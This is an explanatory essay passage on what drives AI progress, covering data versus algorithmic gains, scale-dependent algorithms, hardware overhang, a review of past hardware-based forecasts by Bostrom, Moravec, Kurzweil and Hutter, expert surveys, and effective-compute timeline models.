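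Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of training methods and data. They took one published method and one public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and mixed methods and data from different years. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

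If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, far below the sixfold a year that Epoch AI found. Patel and Han used only public methods and didn't study later stages of training, which explains part of the difference. Their largest models also took only 10^19 operations to train, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and some improvements hardly show up in models that small.

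### Improvements that need large computers

A follow-up from the MIT group looked for such improvements and found that most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were about the same for models of any size, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. Together, these innovations gave less than a tenfold gain and made up less than 10% of the total improvement. Two other changes accounted for 91% of the total when the researchers extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, and both become more valuable as models grow.

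One software advance was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another, to the transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel. The other was a correction to how developers divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* dates the transformer's arrival to 2017 and 2018 and the correction to 2022.

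Both changes would have been worth much less without bigger computers. A statistical model that counts the transformer's whole advantage as software progress leaves out the hardware that made the advantage large. Developers who had kept using LSTMs would also have gained much less from the same hardware. Because hardware and software multiply each other's effects, no division of the credit between them is entirely fair.

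This matters most for predictions that software could improve rapidly while hardware stays the same. Josephson identifies it as a key point of dispute in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If the benefits of the best new algorithms appear only in very large training runs, researchers with a fixed amount of hardware may not find those algorithms, or may gain little from them.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees in principle but expects the effect to be small. His example uses invented numbers:

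1. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026.
2. The company's 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so its software seems to have improved about 3.3-fold.
3. Part of this gain depends on the larger training run. To remove it, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations.
4. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant computation is 2.5-fold.

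The correction is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart, and its training runs tripled in that year. Over a decade, training runs grow by a factor of many thousands, and the correction can be huge. Davidson guesses that AI companies make the short kind of comparison, but the size of the correction will remain uncertain until they publish their data, which he asks them to do.

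### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for much better programs than anyone has written. If the overhang is large, a software advance could take effect at once, because nobody would have to wait for new chips. It could also spread quickly, since running a model takes far less computation than training it.

Overhangs have happened before. With better software, the PCs of 1997 could have played chess at Kasparov's level, about nine years before ordinary PC programs did. If the claims for Gemma 4 hold up, phones with enough memory for a few billion weights could have solved programming problems as well as GPT-4o long before the software existed. Comparisons with the brain suggest that the overhang may be much larger, since one Rubin chip performs about 17 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for everything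 the brain does.

Training might eventually become possible on a single machine as well. A rack of 72 Rubin chips would need 11 years to perform 10^26 operations at its peak 16-bit speed, or 55 years at a typical 20% of that speed. If software kept reducing the computation needed sixfold a year, the same rack could train an equally capable model in a year and a half after two years of progress, and in three months after three. No one knows whether the trend will continue that long. backslashN considers Anthropic's figures already bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters.

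Past overhangs don't prove that there is one now. A reader of hippke's first post objected that beating Deep Blue with less hardware shows only that chess programs were inefficient in 1997. Some problems, such as adding two whole numbers, leave little room for better software because the obvious method is already close to the most efficient one possible.

Even with a large overhang, better software can't make up for every hardware shortfall. As hippke puts it, no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car. The 2020 post estimates that better chess software can make up for less than a thousandfold difference in speed, because a very slow machine can't do much with any program. Memory is a stricter limit, since a machine that can't hold a model's weights may be unable to run it at a useful speed.

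An overhang also needn't lead to a sudden jump. Developers compete to use better algorithms as soon as they find them, and open models that run on gaming cards follow within about a year, so small improvements use up the overhang gradually. A jump would require someone to find a much better algorithm all at once. The evidence on scale suggests that finding one may take a large cluster, even if a single computer can run the result.

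The case for an overhang is strong for abilities that a larger model already has, because better software has repeatedly brought such abilities to smaller machines. For superintelligence, the case rests mostly on comparisons with the brain, which leave open whether a superintelligent program would need a gaming PC, a rack of servers or something larger.

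## Forecasts and expert surveys based on hardware growth

Since the 1970s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating the brain's computing power and extrapolating hardware growth to find when computers would match it. Enough time has passed to check most of the dates they predicted for the hardware.

Bostrom based a forecast on hardware growth in his 1998 paper, as did Moravec in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The inventor Ray Kurzweil made two such forecasts, in books from 1999 and 2005. In 2012, Hutter described a belief that he thought explained much of the optimism about AI at the time.

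| Forecast | Assumed doubling time | Brain's operations per second | Predicted hardware | Predicted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 12 to 18 months | 10^14 to 10^17 | Best supercomputer: 2004–2008 (low estimate) or 2015–2024 (high estimate) | Software around 2012, as a "wild guess" |
| Moravec, 1998 | 12 months | 10^14 | Home computer before 2030 | By about 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | About 10 months in the 2020s | 2 × 10^16 | $4,000 computer in 2019 | 2029 |
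| Kurzweil, 2005 | 12 months and shrinking | 10^16 | $1,000 computer in 2023 | 2029 |
| Hutter, 2012 | 18 months | 10^15 to 10^16 | Single computer in 2032–2042 | Soon after the hardware |

### Supercomputers and home computers

Bostrom's hardware dates were accurate. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about 1/67 of his low estimate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that estimate by October 2005, performing 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed the high estimate in 2016 by its theoretical peak, and the American machine Summit passed it in 2018 on a standard speed test.

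But these machines got much of their speed from having more processors; TaihuLight had about 41,000. Bostrom had already argued in a postscript from 2000 that the speed of individual processors mattered less than how much computing power a fixed sum could buy. His forecast therefore succeeded for large collections of processors, which is weak evidence about how fast a single computer improves.

Moravec's forecast for home computers also came true, if graphics cards count. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, from 2025, performs about 10^14 32-bit operations per second and cost less than $2,500. Moravec had in mind a $1,000 computer, or about $2,000 in today's money. However, he counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. A home computer's main processor might have 16 cores that each complete a few instructions per tick, at about 5 billion ticks per second, which gives a total of less than 10^12 instructions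 per second.

Memory fell much further short. Moravec expected a machine as fast as the brain to have about 100 terabytes, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he decided he could concentrate on speed. NVIDIA's Rubin chip now has only one byte of fast memory for every 60,000 8-bit operations per second.

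### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Kurzweil was much too optimistic about prices. In an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a curve to the calculating machines of the twentieth century:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Its growth rate rises over time because the year is in an exponent within an exponent. Kurzweil explained this with a feedback loop in which better computers add to our knowledge of how to build computers, while spending on computers also grows exponentially.

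Kurzweil's curve reaches 10^16 operations per second per $1,000 in 2023. That year an H100 cost about $30,000 and performed 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or about 7 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is 150 times less than the curve predicted. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap, and the main error was the growth rate. The curve rises 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, while growth of 49% a year, the recent rate Epoch AI found for AI chips, would give about 1,300-fold. If that rate continued, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second around 2036.

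The error matters even more for Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when progress would become too fast for unaided humans to follow. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one step in his argument is that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains perform together. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grew 49% a year from its 2023 level, it would be about 200 million times lower than that by then.

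According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil judged 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, but the magazine found scoring them "difficult and contentious".

### When one chip reached the brain estimates

The belief that Hutter described was too pessimistic. Doubling every 18 months makes computers about 10,000 times as fast in 20 years and a million times as fast in 30. To reach 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second in that time, computers would have had to start at 10^10 to 10^11, roughly the speed of an ordinary PC processor in 2012. NVIDIA's best GPUs already performed about 4 × 10^12.

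The next table shows which of NVIDIA's data-center chips first passed each end of Hutter's range, excluding the speedup from sparse data.

| Precision | 10^15 operations per second | 10^16 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | B200, 2024 (the H100 fell just short in 2022) | None yet; Rubin performs 4 × 10^15 |
| 8 bits | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 |
| 4 bits | B200, 2024 | B300, 2025 (the B200 came close in 2024) |

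At 8 bits, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough to match the brain, the performance of a single chip therefore improved as much in 10 to 14 years as it was expected to in 20 to 30. Hardware arrived earlier than expected by this measure but later by Kurzweil's because the best chips became far more expensive. The chips also got faster by using specialized circuits and shorter numbers, which a curve based on Moore's law doesn't include.

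### Dates for software

Forecasters couldn't tell from hardware growth when anyone would write the software, so each needed a separate argument about that. Bostrom guessed that in about 15 years neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to use them. He expected little from backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, which he thought worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train models with trillions of weights.

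By his low estimate, the hardware arrived in 2005, but he reported no major breakthrough in general AI in 2005 or 2008. By 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient. He expected programmers to develop the software by copying the brain, perhaps using microscopic robots to scan it from the inside, and to have largely mastered the software by 2029. Language models instead learned mostly from text. They now do so many kinds of expert work that 2029 looks like one of the better old forecasts, even though the cheap hardware that was supposed to come first hasn't arrived.

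Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to better machines. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but most AI researchers were still using machines that executed about a million instructions per second, because funding had shrunk and they had switched to ever cheaper computers. Chess programs kept improving throughout this period because computer companies lent them their best machines. After 1990, the computers available to AI researchers doubled in power every year, and programs began to recognize speech and drive cars across the country.

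This explains the slow progress of early AI well. Moravec also correctly expected large computers to do the training, after which developers would copy the results to many smaller machines. But his argument doesn't establish how much hardware is enough, and his estimate kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating the brain at 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In the 1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. By 1998 he didn't expect cheap enough machines until the 2020s, partly because nobody had funded the huge project he once imagined.

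His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly said would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy was right that AI needed better ideas, but no computer of that time could have run anything like today's language models.

Bostrom also expected hardware to take AI beyond human level without new software. Once a program matched a human, a computer twice as fast would be available after 18 months, and a few more doublings would produce what he then called "weak superintelligence" and later called speed superintelligence. Three doublings would take four and a half years at that rate. Erdil estimates that the speed of a single stream of text at a fixed cost doubles about every six years, so three doublings would take about 18 years. The delay may matter less than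 it seems, because language models already write much faster than people.

### What researchers say about hardware

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of AI researchers, which 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 had 352 and 738 respondents. Most questions went to random subsets of the researchers.

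One question asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if each of five inputs had been halved in turn: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But opinions varied widely, and respondents considered all five inputs important. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

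The comparison is somewhat biased toward computing, because for computing costs "half" meant half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of arithmetic falls by 30% a year, as Zheng and colleagues found, it falls about 35-fold in a decade. Half of that on a logarithmic scale is a sixfold fall, which would leave computing six times as expensive as it really is, a much larger change than halving funding. Unusually many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. And cheaper computing can mean more chips as well as better ones, so the answers don't show how much researchers think a better single computer would help.

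An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Of the 549 experts contacted, 170 replied, and the results are on the website of the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI) conference. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Today's language models depend on the last three, so the experts' top choice was a poor guide to how AI would develop.

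Researchers don't generally expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI as quickly as Bostrom's argument from faster processors suggests. In the 2023 survey, 282 researchers estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions after first matching them at every task. The median estimate was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty.

A question's wording can greatly change the answers. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are very similar. Such surveys are therefore better evidence of how much experts disagree than of any particular date.

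### Hardware in current forecasts

In newer forecasting models, hardware is one input among several. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model uses the brain to help estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It then projects hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains. Epoch AI's interactive model uses the same three kinds of input but estimates the required computation differently.

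Forecasters often combine growth in computation and improvements in algorithms into one measure, "effective compute". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines its growth between two models as the computation developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, divided by the computation they used for the older model. If developers double the computation and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold.

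Effective compute has recently grown about 30-fold a year. The table shows how long a million-fold increase would take if one input stopped improving and the others kept their recent rates.

| Input that stops improving | What it measures | Recent growth per year | Time to a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30-fold | 4.1 years |
| Performance per dollar | Mostly the single chip | 1.5-fold | 4.6 years |
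| Spending | Mostly the number of chips and how long they run | 3.4-fold | 6.3 years |
| Algorithms and data | Software | 6-fold | 8.6 years |

By this calculation, a halt in chip improvement would delay the result by only about six months. The delay would be longer if spending also stopped growing, as it eventually must. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In forecasts that include automated research, such as Davidson and colleagues' model, software or chip design can improve faster as AI systems take over the work.

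These models count total training operations and their cost, but not the serial speed or memory of one machine, so they can't show whether making a single computer faster would make it superintelligent.

Forecasters may disagree with a model's output even when it uses their own inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Epoch AI's model. With inputs from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With inputs from the tournament's experts, the model gave 65%, while the experts gave 16%. Most of the difference between these inputs and Epoch AI's came from spending and algorithms, not from chips.

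The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. A panelist can make such a forecast without projecting hardware growth, by judging how quickly AI is improving at the work itself.
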